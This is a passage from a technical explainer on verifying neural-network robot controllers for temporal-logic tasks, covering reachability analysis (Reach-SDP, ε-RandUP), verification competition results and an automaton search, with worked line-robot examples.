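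More recent work trains a controller that also receives the task as an input. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo et al., 2025) takes the regions to reach and avoid from the automaton's transitions, so the controller can respond when the forbidden regions change. However, a direct encoding of the task grows exponentially with the number of regions. With n regions, it needs n numbers for the label to reach and 2ⁿ for the labels to avoid, or 1,034 numbers for ten regions.

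*Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite for this type of learning, describes training a controller network on randomly sampled reach-avoid tasks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A second network estimates the probability that the robot will enter the avoid set, and a third determines how heavily that risk counts against the reward in each state.

This addresses the fixed library's mismatch, but a learned risk estimate is not a proof. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that optimising a reward on experience gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller. A network trained this way therefore still needs the same check as one trained by imitation.

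### Constraining the network during training

In *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, Sun and Shoukry (2022) build part of the guarantee into the training. They use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise affine, meaning it divides the state space into pieces and computes u = Kx + b with a fixed K and b on each piece. They divide the state space into cells and the possible values of (K, b) into boxes. They then train one small network for each pair of a cell and a box, and require the network's K and b to stay inside the box everywhere in the cell.

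For example, suppose the line robot is in the cell [0, 1] and the box limits K to between −0.6 and −0.4 and b to between 1.8 and 2.2. The next position is (1 + K)x + b, which is at least 1.8 and at most 0.6 + 2.2 = 2.8. Every network that meets the constraint therefore moves the robot from [0, 1] into [1.8, 2.8]. The controller for A, with K = −0.5 and b = 2, is one such network.

Sun and Shoukry enforce the constraint by combining PPO with a projection, which replaces the output-layer weights with ones that satisfy the constraint and minimise a bound on the change in the network's output. Changing only the output layer does not move the boundaries between the pieces, and K and b depend linearly on the new weights. The projection is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

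Each network then corresponds to one symbol in a discrete model, a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of moving from one cell to another under each box. When a task arrives, a program combines this model with the task's DFA and works backwards from the accepting states to choose a network for each cell, automaton state and time step. A single automaton transition may use many of these networks in a row. If V is the success probability calculated on the discrete model, the real one satisfies

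|P(the system satisfies φ) − V| ≤ H · Z · Δ

where H is the number of time steps, Z is the number of automaton states, and Δ shrinks towards zero as the cells and boxes get smaller. The factor in front can be demanding. For 35 steps and four automaton states it is 140, so keeping the error below 0.01 requires Δ to be below about 0.00007.

Sun and Shoukry trained 658 networks, each with one hidden layer of 6 neurons, in 2,368 seconds, or 3.6 seconds per network. They then tested the simulated robot on five new maps. On one of them, a 35-step route needed 28 networks that had not been trained. The program trained all 28 in 10.5 seconds by starting from the most similar existing networks. They also compared the method with plain imitation on a fixed reach-avoid task. They found starting states that led to collisions for the best imitation networks, which ranged from two layers of 10 neurons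 to three layers of 128. Their method reached the goal safely from the same states.

The difficulty is the number of cells. A full library for 4,096 cells and 900 boxes, the largest combination in their timing tests, would contain about 3.7 million networks, so they train only the networks a task needs. Their other scaling test goes up to ten state dimensions, with 324 cells in two dimensions and 59,049 in ten. On a uniform grid, that is 18 divisions per dimension in two dimensions but only three in ten. The ten-dimensional computation finishes in about 34 minutes, but such coarse cells would make the error bound much weaker.

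This approach suits systems with few state variables and frequently changing maps, where a probability of success is enough. Wang and colleagues need far fewer networks and can use existing ones, but they only find out afterwards whether a network is good enough.

O'Quinn and Taylor (2025) also aim for correctness by construction in *Automated Synthesis of Verified Neural Network Controllers from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their pipeline turns an LTL specification into verified deep networks, with guarantees for both safety and liveness (something good eventually happens). They propose it for uses such as controlling critical infrastructure. Other methods train a controller together with a certificate that proves a property of the closed loop.

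### What a poorly trained network costs

A bad network can waste computation and cause the method to miss solutions, but it can't make the method return a wrong answer, because each network must pass verification first. For example, Wang and colleagues computed reachable sets over a long horizon for a drone controller trained on only 100 data points, and none of the sets fit inside the target.

A network can also succeed from every starting state and still fail the check. Suppose the line robot uses u = 0.1(4 − x) to reach A, a slower version of the original rule. From 1 it enters A at step 11, and from 0 at step 14. Both runs complete the task, but the check requires a single H for the whole starting set. At step 11, only some of the possible positions are in A, so the set of possible positions lies in neither the waiting set nor the trigger set, and the method rejects the transition. The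 original rule brings both runs into A at step 2. Training should therefore reward a controller for quickly bringing together runs from different starting states, which the success rate does not measure.

After a failed check, the designer does not know whether the network is unsafe or the computed sets were too large. The designer can retrain the network, but Kresse and colleagues point out that this changes the controller everywhere and may introduce new failures. In a shared library, retraining also invalidates every earlier check that used the old network.

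They instead repair the controller locally, using a procedure called ReachECO. Blocking the last action before a violation is often too late, since a car may already be going too fast to brake. ReachECO therefore works backwards through the failed reachability analysis, one step at a time, until it finds a point where different actions lead to a safe continuation. It then changes the controller only in the affected cells of the state space. They proved that the procedure terminates and that its repairs are sound, and used it successfully on cruise-control, docking and car benchmarks. ReachECO requires a controller that applies one fixed action throughout each cell, so it cannot directly repair the ReLU networks that Wang and colleagues use.

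## Checking that a network makes one transition safely

A controller can produce infinitely many runs, at least one for each possible starting state. Simulating some of them can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, so Wang and colleagues check whole sets of states at once. They begin with the entry set, which contains every state the system may be in when the automaton enters q. For the first transition of a mission, this is the given set of starting states.

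### The test

Let R(t) be the reachable set after t steps, meaning all the states the system can be in if it starts in the entry set and uses the chosen controller. R(t) is usually too hard to compute exactly, so a tool computes an over-approximation R̄(t), which contains R(t) and may be larger. The transition from q to q′ passes the test if, for some number of steps H ≥ 1,

- R̄(t) ⊆ X(q → q) for t = 0, …, H − 1
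- R̄(H) ⊆ X(q → q′)

These are the two conditions for a single run, applied to whole sets. Every state the system can be in at step t belongs to R(t), which lies inside R̄(t). If R̄(t) fits inside the waiting set, R(t) does too, so the conclusion holds for every starting state and every allowed disturbance.

The argument works only if the computed set contains the true set. The 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues prints this inclusion the wrong way round, with R̄(t) inside R(t). If a tool returned [2, 2.2] when the true set was [2, 2.5], the check would miss a forbidden strip at [2.3, 2.4]. The tool used in that paper computes sets that are large enough, so the error does not affect the results. The 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues prints the inclusion correctly.

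A program can run the test in one pass. It computes R̄(1), R̄(2) and so on, continues as long as each set fits in the waiting set, accepts when one fits in the trigger set, and rejects when one fits in neither. At most one H can pass, because the waiting and trigger sets don't overlap. If a controller keeps the system in the waiting set, the program might never stop, so Wang and colleagues fix a maximum horizon and treat reaching it as a failure.

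The condition at step 0 is necessary for a mission's first transition, because the automaton has to read the label of the starting position. On later transitions, the automaton has already read the label of the entry state, so the condition can be too strict. For example, ◇(A ∧ ○◇A) requires the robot to be in A at two different steps. Once the robot first reaches A, the waiting set is everything outside A. The robot is still in A, so the test fails at step 0, even though the robot could finish the task by staying where it is for one more step.

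### The line robot, exactly and with intervals

With the controller for A, the line robot's next position is x + 0.5(4 − x) = 0.5x + 2. This function increases with x, so its values at 0 and 1 are the endpoints of the exact reachable set from [0, 1]. Naive interval arithmetic, the simplest way to over-approximate that set, replaces every quantity in the calculation with a range.

| Step | Exact set | Naive intervals |
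|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1 | [2, 2.5] | [1.5, 3] |
| 2 | [3, 3.25] | [2, 4.25] |
| 3 | [3.5, 3.625] | [1.875, 5.25] |

The exact sets pass with H = 2, since [0, 1] and [2, 2.5] lie below 3 and [3, 3.25] lies in A. The intervals fail at step 1, because [1.5, 3] touches A at 3 and so fits in neither the waiting set nor the trigger set. From step 2 on, the intervals are too wide to fit in A.

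The intervals grow because the calculation treats position and input as independent. For x in [0, 1], the input 0.5(4 − x) lies in [1.5, 2]. Adding the two ranges gives [1.5, 3], but the upper end combines x = 1 with the input 2, which the controller applies only at x = 0. If the current range has width w, the input's range has width 0.5w and the sum has width 1.5w. The controller actually halves the distance between any two runs, so the true width is 0.5w. The ratio of the computed width to the true width therefore triples at every step.

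One remedy is to keep expressions in terms of x for as long as possible. A program that first simplifies x + 0.5(4 − x) to 0.5x + 2 gets the exact sets even with intervals. Real networks do not simplify this neatly, but a tool can bound the network's output above and below by linear functions of the state, then combine these bounds with the dynamics before computing any ranges.

Another is to split the starting set into pieces and check each separately. For a piece [a, a + w], two steps of naive interval arithmetic give [3 + 0.25a − w, 3 + 0.25a + 1.25w]. For the piece starting at 0, the lower end is 3 − w, which is below A's edge however small the piece is. Splitting fails here because the run from 0 lands exactly on the edge of A, which leaves no room for error in the bounds. If A began at 2.9, ten pieces of width 0.1 would be enough.

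### When the set straddles an edge

The slow controller u = 0.1(4 − x) fails the test even with exact sets, because its runs reach A at different steps. The original controller has the same problem if the line robot's set of possible starting positions is [0, 2.5]. After one step the reachable set is [2, 3.25], which is only partly inside A because A begins at 3. Runs that start at 2 or above have reached A by then, and the rest reach it one step later.

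A disturbance can cause the same problem. If it shifts the robot by up to 0.1 at every step, the sets from [0, 1] become [1.9, 2.6] and [2.85, 3.4], and the second set straddles the edge.

The repair is to track pairs of system state and automaton state. When the system moves from x to x⁺, the pair (x, q) becomes

(x⁺, δ(q, L(x⁺)))

The program cuts each reachable set along the boundaries of the regions and gives each piece its own automaton state. For the start [0, 2.5], this gives:

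| Step | Positions with the automaton in q₀ | Positions with the automaton in q₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 2.5] | none |
| 1 | from 2 up to, but not including, 3 | [3, 3.25] |
| 2 | none | [3, 3.625] |

At step 2 every pair is in q₁ and no pair has been in the trap. The program also has to confirm that robots that arrive early stay in the waiting set of q₁ while the same controller keeps running. They do, because they stay in A, so the program can accept the transition. This version of the test would also accept the slow controller.

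Cutting sets leaves more of them to follow, since one set may break into several pieces at each step. Kresse and colleagues also face this problem in ReachECO, where they cut boxes of reachable states along the boundaries of the controller's cells. They limit the number of boxes by merging those that fall into the same cell. The test in the 2022 and 2023 papers doesn't cut sets, so it is simpler but rejects more transitions.

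### Why no algorithm can settle every case

A better tool can tighten the sets, but Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can always decide whether a system with a ReLU controller ever reaches a target set. This holds even when the system's next state is just the network's output, there is only one starting state, all weights are whole numbers, and the network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

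Their proof turns a computer program into a controller. A two-counter machine is a very simple program with two counters and three kinds of instruction: add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Despite its simplicity, no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually stops. Schilling and Zimmermann use the system's three state variables to store the current line number and the two counters, and build a network that carries out one instruction per step. Only the instruction on the current line should have an effect, so the network has to detect which line that is. ReLUs can do this: for whole numbers p and ℓ,

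ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

equals 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. The closed loop then runs the program, and it reaches the target set "the line number is that of the stop instruction" exactly when the program stops.

This result applies to the transition test. When there is a single starting state and the waiting set contains everything outside the target, the exact test passes for some H if and only if the system reaches the target. No algorithm can therefore decide in every case whether a suitable H exists, even with perfect reachable sets, so any implementation needs some rule for giving up, such as a maximum horizon.

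The proof relies on an unlimited number of steps. For a fixed H, a ReLU network and linear dynamics turn a starting set with flat faces into a finite collection of such sets, so exact computation is possible in principle, but the number of sets can become enormous. Even deciding whether a single pass through a ReLU network can reach a given output set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in the worst case.

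### Reach-SDP: known linear dynamics

For the drone, Wang and colleagues used a tool by Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, which requires known linear dynamics. The tool replaces each neuron with a few inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. For a ReLU with input x and output y, these are

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y² = xy

The equation forces y to be either 0 or x, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. Hu and colleagues add inequalities that link pairs of neurons. They also treat the motor limits as two extra ReLU layers, so the projection onto allowed inputs needs no separate method.

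A small example shows how such constraints lead to a proof. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and we want to show that y = ReLU(x) is at most 1. The following identity holds for all numbers x and y:

1 − y = ½(1 − x²) + (xy − y²) + ½(1 − y)² + ½(x − y)²

The first term on the right is non-negative because x is between −1 and 1. The second is zero because y² = xy, and the other two are squares. So 1 − y cannot be negative. The proof consists of the two weights, ½ for the constraint on x and 1 for the constraint on the neuron, and the fact that the remaining terms form a sum of squares.

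Reach-SDP searches for such weights for the whole closed loop. Let z be the list containing the current state, the output of every neuron and the number 1. Each constraint is a quadratic expression zᵀMz with its own matrix M, and the tool looks for matrices that satisfy

M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0

where ⪯ 0 means that the sum gives zᵀMz ≤ 0 for every z. The expression for M_in is non-negative whenever the current state lies in the starting set. The one for M_mid is non-negative for all values that the network can produce. The one for M_out is at most zero exactly when the next state lies on the right side of a surface that bounds the candidate set. If all three add up to at most zero and the first two are non-negative, the third must be at most zero. So every possible next state is on the right side of that surface.

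Finding these matrices means solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle reliably. The solver looks for the smallest candidate set that satisfies the condition, and that set becomes the starting set for the next step. The drone's controllers have 60 hidden neurons, so with six state variables and three inputs, each matrix is 73 by 73.

The designer chooses the shape of the candidate set. For a polytope, which has flat faces, the designer fixes the directions of the faces, and the solver moves each face inwards as far as it can, solving one optimization problem per face. A polytope can fit very tightly, but good directions are hard to find when there are many state variables. An ellipsoid fits less closely, but it needs only one optimization problem and suits larger systems better.

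Hu and colleagues tried polytopes with eight faces on a system with two state variables, position and velocity. They proved that a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons moves every state in the starting set to a small region around the origin within six steps. For a quadrotor with six state variables and a network with two layers of 32 neurons, they used ellipsoids and proved a reach-avoid task over ten steps, or one second of flight. Both starting sets were small. The quadrotor's had a radius of 5 centimetres in position, if the model's unit is the metre.

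Wang and colleagues started their drone from an ellipsoid with a radius of 0.5 in each position coordinate, ten times as large. In their first case study, the sets for steps 1 and 2 avoided both obstacles, and the set for step 3 fitted inside the target ℓ2. The over-approximation has little time to grow in three steps, so this success is weak evidence that the check would work for longer flights.

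*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaces the semidefinite program with a linear program, which is much easier to solve, and splits the starting set to reduce the overestimate. Its method, ReachLP, also allows for uncertainty in the dynamics.

### ε-RandUP: a simulator and random samples

Reach-SDP does not apply to the nonlinear or simulated systems of the 2023 paper. For these, Wang and colleagues used ε-RandUP, a method analysed by Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*. It has three steps:

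1. Draw M random states from the starting set.
2. Simulate one step from each of them.
3. Take the convex hull of the results, which is the smallest convex set that contains them, and extend it by a distance ε in every direction.

A disturbance counts as an additional input, so the samples have to cover its possible values too.

The hull of the samples is almost always too small, because random samples rarely hit the extreme points. The padding compensates for this. Lew and colleagues prove that the padded hull contains the true reachable set with probability at least 1 − δ, under three assumptions:

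- The simulated function has a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning that two inputs a distance d apart lead to outputs at most Ld apart.
- Every ball of radius ε/(2L) around a boundary point of the starting set has at least some known probability Λ of receiving any given sample.
- The boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the starting set.

The error probability is then

δ = D · (1 − Λ)^M

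where D is the number of balls of radius ε/(2L) needed to cover the boundary of the starting set. The formula has a simple explanation. A given ball receives none of the M samples with probability at most (1 − Λ)^M, so the probability that any of the D balls stays empty is at most D times that. If none is empty, every boundary point is within ε/L of a sample. Its output is then within ε of a simulated output, and the padding covers it.

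For the line robot's first step from [0, 1], L is 0.5 and the boundary is the two points 0 and 1. If ε = 0.1, the balls have radius 0.1, and a uniform sample falls within 0.1 of a given endpoint with probability 0.1. With 100 samples, δ is at most 2 · 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. The padded hull is then close to [1.9, 2.6]. Repeating the procedure from that interval gives about [2.85, 3.4], as with the disturbance of 0.1. This set straddles the edge of A, so the test fails. Any padding, however small, would make the original transition fail, because its exact set already touches the edge.

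Each assumption can fail in practice. A simulator produces outputs but does not give the value of L, which the theorem needs. Wang and colleagues omit L when they list the quantities that determine δ (the number of state variables, ε and M), but if the assumed L is too small, the stated probability is wrong. The third assumption fails if the dynamics fold the starting set so that interior points end up on the outside. For example, the function x(1 − x) sends both endpoints of [0, 1] to 0 and the midpoint to 0.25, so samples near the endpoints would miss the largest output. The proof still works if the samples cover the whole starting set densely, but that requires more balls and more samples. Either way, D grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

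Sampling has the advantage of avoiding most of the excess growth in the computed sets that occurs with formal methods. Lew and colleagues compared ε-RandUP with ReachLP on a linear system with two state variables and a network with two layers of five neurons. Both gave accurate sets over five steps. By nine steps, ReachLP's sets were clearly too large, even after it had split the starting set into 16 pieces, while ε-RandUP's sets, computed from 1,000 samples, stayed close to the true ones.

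This comparison only partly applies to the 2023 method. Lew and colleagues simulated each sample from the original starting set through all nine steps and padded the result once. Wang and colleagues draw new samples from the padded set at every step, so each set contains the padding from all the earlier ones. This is harmless on the line robot, because the controller halves the old padding at each step and the total never exceeds 2ε. A system that pushes nearby states apart would magnify the old padding. Sampling the whole run at once avoids this buildup, but L must then bound how far apart two runs can drift over all the steps, so the same guarantee can require many more samples.

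### The simulated ground robot

The main simulation in the 2023 paper shows how the number of samples can determine whether a transition passes. The method first tries the route that takes the ground robot to ℓ3 and then to ℓ1. Wang and colleagues ran the analysis with two settings:

| | 600,000 samples per set | 50,000 samples per set |
|---|---|---|
| Padding ε | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Stated probability that one set is large enough | above 0.9996 | above 0.9999 |
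| To ℓ3 | passes at step 7 | passes |
| From there to ℓ1 | passes at step 26 | fails; the sets meet the obstacles |
| Total time for the sets | 66 seconds | 12 seconds |

The robot, the networks and the map were the same in both columns. The second transition failed with fewer samples because the larger padding made the computed sets overlap the obstacles, although the more precise analysis showed that the robot avoids them. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of sample size, since the run with 50,000 samples also aimed for a higher probability, which required more padding. Even so, 54 more seconds of computation were enough to verify a controller that the quicker check would have rejected. A designer who sees a transition fail can try more samples before retraining the network.

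### What the probability means

The proof for this mission uses 33 computed sets, 7 for the first transition and 26 for the second, and it is valid if all 33 contain the true ones. Wang and colleagues multiply the probabilities:

0.9996³³ ≈ 0.9869

Multiplying is justified if the program draws fresh samples at every step and the bound of 0.9996 holds for each step whatever happened in earlier steps. The union bound gives almost the same answer however the errors are related. Under this bound, the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, here 33 × 0.0004 = 0.0132, so the probability of no error is at least 0.9868.

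Both calculations assume that 0.9996 applies to all 33 sets. Wang and colleagues state that figure for the original starting set, and the same number of samples gives a weaker guarantee for a larger set. The later sets include accumulated padding, so the figure needs checking for the largest one.

The 2023 paper reports a probability of at least 0.9869 that the robot satisfies the formula. This probability measures confidence in the analysis, so it does not imply 13 failures in 1,000 runs. The randomness comes from the samples that the program draws before the robot moves. If all 33 sets are large enough, every simulated run from the starting set satisfies the formula. If one of them is too small, the proof is invalid, but the robot may still succeed every time. Supermartingale certificates, which are functions whose expected value does not increase along a run, lead to bounds on the success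 rate over runs.

If a controller can fail from some starting state, a 33-step check of this kind wrongly accepts it with probability at most about 1.3%. The share of accepted controllers that are correct also depends on how many bad ones the designer tests, so it may not be 98.7%. If the designer tests 50 bad controllers, the probability of accepting at least one could be as high as 48%. The same risk arises in a search that tries many transitions and controllers. Repeating a successful check with fresh samples takes about another minute for this robot and reduces the bound from 1.3% to less than 0.02%.

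### What current tools can verify

Newer tools can handle nonlinear dynamics without random samples. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* describes four of them: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. All four compute over-approximations from the equations of motion, so any guarantee they give is free of sampling error. Because they need those equations, ε-RandUP is still useful when only a simulator is available.

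The benchmark closest to a single automaton transition is a navigation task. A robot with four state variables starts in a square 0.2 wide and must avoid an obstacle for six seconds and be in the goal region at the end. The organisers provide two networks with the same architecture of two layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on sets of uncertain states instead of single points.

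| Tool | Standard network | Network trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified in 412 s | verified in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified in 135 s, with 640 pieces | verified in 22 s, with 25 pieces |
| immrax | no result reported | verified in 33 s, with 225 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified in 7.6 s |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the second network, and it could verify the first only by repeatedly splitting the starting set. A designer who controls the training may therefore gain more from producing a network that is easy to verify than from switching tools. The networks in the libraries of Wang and colleagues were trained only to imitate a solver, so they are probably harder to check than they need to be.

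The competition tools can also return a third answer, "falsified", when they find a run that violates the specification. CORA, for instance, simulates random runs to look for a violation, then confirms any it finds with reachability analysis. On a benchmark with a model airplane, three tools each found a violation in under seven seconds. Adding this step to the transition test would take little computation, and a designer could often use the result to tell whether a check failed because of a bad controller or overly large sets.

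Scale remains a problem. The networks in the competition have at most five hidden layers and 1,000 neurons. CORA verified a quadrotor with 12 state variables in 33 seconds, but CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each direction. No tool has verified the full spacecraft-docking benchmark, which has only four state variables but a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the target. CORA's simulated runs look stable on this benchmark, but its computed sets grow out of control. JuliaReach verified a version with half the range of starting velocities.

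The verification result can also depend on how the controller's timing is modelled. In most of the benchmarks, the controller measures the state at fixed intervals and holds the control input constant in between. The other three tools verified the single-pendulum controller under this model, but Immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously, and in that case the controller violates its specification. A transition is therefore verified only for the update schedule that the designer analysed.

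The competition results changed little between the December 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues and the July 2026 report. Both competitions used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware, and the returning tools verified and falsified essentially the same cases. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on one double-pendulum task from 40 minutes to 14, which would still be slow for a search that must check many transitions.

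## Searching the automaton for a sequence of checked transitions

The test for a transition needs an entry set, which depends on how the robot reached that transition. Wang and colleagues therefore cannot check every transition in advance and then look for a path. Their program tests a transition only when the search reaches it, and starts each test from the set where the previous one ended.

### The search step by step

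Depth-first search follows one path through a graph as far as it can, then returns to the latest point that still has an untried branch. Here the graph is the automaton, without the transitions that no label can trigger. The program keeps track of the current automaton state, its entry set, the path so far, the controllers chosen along that path and the states already visited. It starts in q₀, with the robot's possible starting states as the entry set, and proceeds as follows:

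1. Pick an unvisited successor of the current state at random and mark it as visited.
2. Run the reachability test with each controller assigned to that transition until one passes.
3. If one passes, record the controller and its number of steps H. Move to the new state, and use the last reachable set, R̄(H), as its entry set.
4. If the new state is accepting, return the recorded controllers and durations.
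5. If no controller passes, discard the transition. If the current state has no unvisited successor left, go back along the path to the latest state that has one, delete the controllers recorded since then, and restore that state's entry set from memory.
6. If no state on the path has an unvisited successor, report that there is no verified plan.

The printed pseudocode is less restrictive than this in step 1. It draws from all successors, including the current state and states the program has already explored, so a literal implementation may repeat checks.

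For the line robot, the search needs two tests:

| Current state | Entry set | Controller | Reachable sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | [0, 1] | A | [2, 2.5], [3, 3.25] | enters q₁ at step 2 |
| q₁ | [3, 3.25] | B | [6, 6.125], [7.5, 7.5625], [8.25, 8.28125] | accepts at step 3 |

The plan uses controller A for two steps, then controller B for three. The single run from 0 suggested this plan, and the search proves that it works for every starting point in [0, 1].

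In the full automaton, q₀ also has a transition to the trap. The search could try this transition first, and on another map might even verify it, although the trap has no path to acceptance. A program can prevent this by first deleting every state that has no such path.

The random choice in step 1 affects only the running time and which plan the search finds. Wang and colleagues note that any other graph search would work. For example, breadth-first search would find a plan with the fewest controllers. Jothimurugan's group orders a similar search by learned success rates.

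### Why the search copies automaton states

Suppose a drone has to visit ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 in any order. Once it has visited ℓ1 and ℓ2, the automaton is in the same state whichever came first, but the drone is in whichever it visited last. The controller for ℓ3 may fail from ℓ2 and succeed from ℓ1. If the program marked the automaton state as visited after the controller failed from ℓ2, it would never try the controller from ℓ1.

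Wang and colleagues solve this before the search starts by replacing each state that has several incoming transitions with one copy per incoming transition. Each copy keeps all of the state's outgoing transitions. This gives the next states more incoming transitions, so the program has to work outwards from q₀. If the automaton has no cycles, the result is a tree, and each node needs only one entry set because exactly one path leads to it.

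The tree can be far larger than the automaton. If the task is to visit N separate regions in any order, the automaton has 2^N states, while each tree node is an ordered list of the regions visited so far. There are N!/(N − k)! ordered lists of k regions, so summing over k from 0 to N gives about 2.718 · N! nodes.

| Regions | Automaton states | Tree nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 65 |
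| 6 | 64 | 1,957 |
| 8 | 256 | 109,601 |

Every node except the root stands for one possible transition check. The ground robot's two checks with 600,000 samples took an average of 33 seconds each. At that rate, the 109,600 checks for eight regions would take about 42 days. If the first path works, though, the search needs only eight checks, which would take less than five minutes. An early failure also shortens the search. If the robot can't reach one particular region first, that failed check removes 13,700 nodes.

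The program doesn't have to build the tree in advance. It can create each copy when the search reaches it and discard it when backtracking, so that only the current path is stored. This saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of checks. Reducing the checks would require entry sets that don't depend on the whole history. If one fixed set covered every arrival in a region, a node would only have to record which regions the robot had visited and which came last. Eight regions would then need 1,025 nodes.

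### Automata with cycles

Some automata cannot be turned into finite trees. For example, the formula ◇(a ∧ ○b) requires that, at some point, a holds and b holds one step later. Its automaton has a start state, a second state for "a held at the last step" and an accepting state. From the second state, a label with b leads to the accepting state, a label with a but not b keeps the automaton where it is, and a label with neither leads back to the start. The automaton therefore has a cycle, so there are infinitely many paths through it.

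Formulas without "next" can have cycles too. For example, ◇(A ∧ (¬C U B)) requires a robot to go from A to B without touching C on the way. If it touches C, it has to start again from A.

The copying step in the 2022 paper doesn't address this. In the automaton for ◇(a ∧ ○b), each state has only one incoming transition from another state, so the procedure makes no copies. The list of visited states then stops the search from returning to the start. The search finishes, but it misses every plan that goes around the cycle.

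The line robot's controllers halve the distance between any two runs at each step. If the robot goes round a loop and enters a region again, its entry set may be much smaller than the first time, and a transition that failed before may then pass. To find such plans, the program must make a new copy on each round, and it needs a rule for stopping.

The search can limit the number of transitions in a plan. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* recommends this for its own method because an automaton with cycles generally has infinitely many paths to acceptance. If the only cycles are self-loops, no path is longer than the number of automaton states, so a limit equal to that number excludes no paths.

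Another is to compare entry sets. Suppose the search has failed from automaton state q with entry set E, and later arrives in q with a set E′ that contains E. A plan that worked from all of E′ would also work from all of E, so the program can discard E′. It can also turn back if a cycle ends in a set that contains the one it started from, because going round the cycle made no progress. Discarding sets can't make a returned plan wrong, but it can make the search miss a plan if the first search was not exhaustive, or if the reachability tool sometimes computes a tighter result for a larger set. The search may still never end, since the entry sets may keep shrinking, so it is safest to set a depth limit as well.

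### Three drone missions

Wang and colleagues tested the search on three missions for a simulated drone. The first was the mission with two obstacles and two regions to visit in either order, where the transition to ℓ2 passed at step 3. From the set computed for that step, the controller for ℓ1 also avoided the obstacles and arrived three steps later. The plan was therefore to run the controller for ℓ2 for three steps, then the controller for ℓ1 for three more.

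In the second mission, either region was enough. The controller for ℓ1, deliberately trained on only 100 data points, failed its check, so the program tried the controller for ℓ2, which passed at step 6.

The third mission was to visit ℓ1 before ℓ2, and the program found no verified plan. It used the well-trained controllers from the first mission and a starting set of the same size, centred about 0.24 units from the original. On the way to ℓ1, one computed set lay entirely inside ℓ2. The computed set contains the true reachable set, so every run from the starting set was in ℓ2 at that step, which violates the formula. Overestimation therefore cannot explain the failure. In the first mission, the same two controllers visited the regions in the opposite order from almost the same place, so a designer who didn't mind the order could probably have solved the problem by reversing it.

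These missions test the transition check more than the automaton search. The first needed two checks and no backtracking. The second replaced a controller within one transition, and the third stopped at its first transition. The longest chain in the 2023 paper has three transitions, of 11, 15 and 11 steps, and the automaton for that task allows only one route.

Backtracking would matter in one case in that paper. With 50,000 samples, the ground robot's transition to ℓ3 passed and the next one, to ℓ1, failed. The search should then go back and try ℓ1 first, but Wang and colleagues do not report whether that order passes. Neither paper therefore provides evidence about how the search performs on an automaton with many routes.

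### Why a returned plan is correct

The method is sound if every plan it returns satisfies the formula from every starting state. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that soundness follows from the construction, and their 2023 paper gives a longer argument by induction along the plan.

Suppose the plan passes through automaton states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the initial state and sₙ is accepting. Let Eₖ be the entry set of sₖ, and let tₖ be the time at which the plan enters sₖ, with t₀ = 0. The claim is that in every run from the starting set, two things hold at time tₖ:

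- the system's state is in Eₖ
- the automaton is in sₖ after reading the label at time tₖ

At time 0, the system is in E₀ by assumption. The first test requires E₀ to lie in the waiting set of s₀, so the first label leaves the automaton in s₀.

Suppose the claim holds for k, and the next controller runs for H steps. Because the transition passed its test, the automaton stays in sₖ until step H and then moves to sₖ₊₁, with the system in the last computed set. This set is Eₖ₊₁, so the claim holds for k + 1.

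By induction, every run reaches the accepting state sₙ. Since the formula is co-safe, nothing the robot does afterwards can undo this.

The proof assumes that the computed sets are large enough. Reach-SDP guarantees this, apart from numerical error in the solver, whereas ε-RandUP makes it very likely but not certain.

The argument has a gap when the initial state has no self-loop. In that case, Wang and colleagues drop the condition at step 0, so the automaton never reads the label of the starting position.

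The printed test can accept a plan that violates the formula, as the line robot shows. The formula ○A requires the robot to be in A at step 1. Its automaton takes the first transition on any label, then accepts if the second label contains A. From [0, 1], the controller for A moves the robot into [2, 2.5] and then [3, 3.25]. The test counts the first step as the transition on any label and the second as the transition on A, so it accepts the plan even though the robot doesn't reach A until step 2.

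The program can fix this by reading the starting label first and beginning the search in the automaton state that label leads to. If the starting set contains several labels, the program has to split the set. None of the missions in the two papers uses "next", so this error does not affect their results.

### Plans the search can miss

Wang and colleagues say that their method is generally not complete, meaning that it may fail to find a plan even when one exists, and they give three reasons.

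The computed sets may be too large, as with the ground robot and 50,000 samples. This problem shrinks with better tools or more computation.

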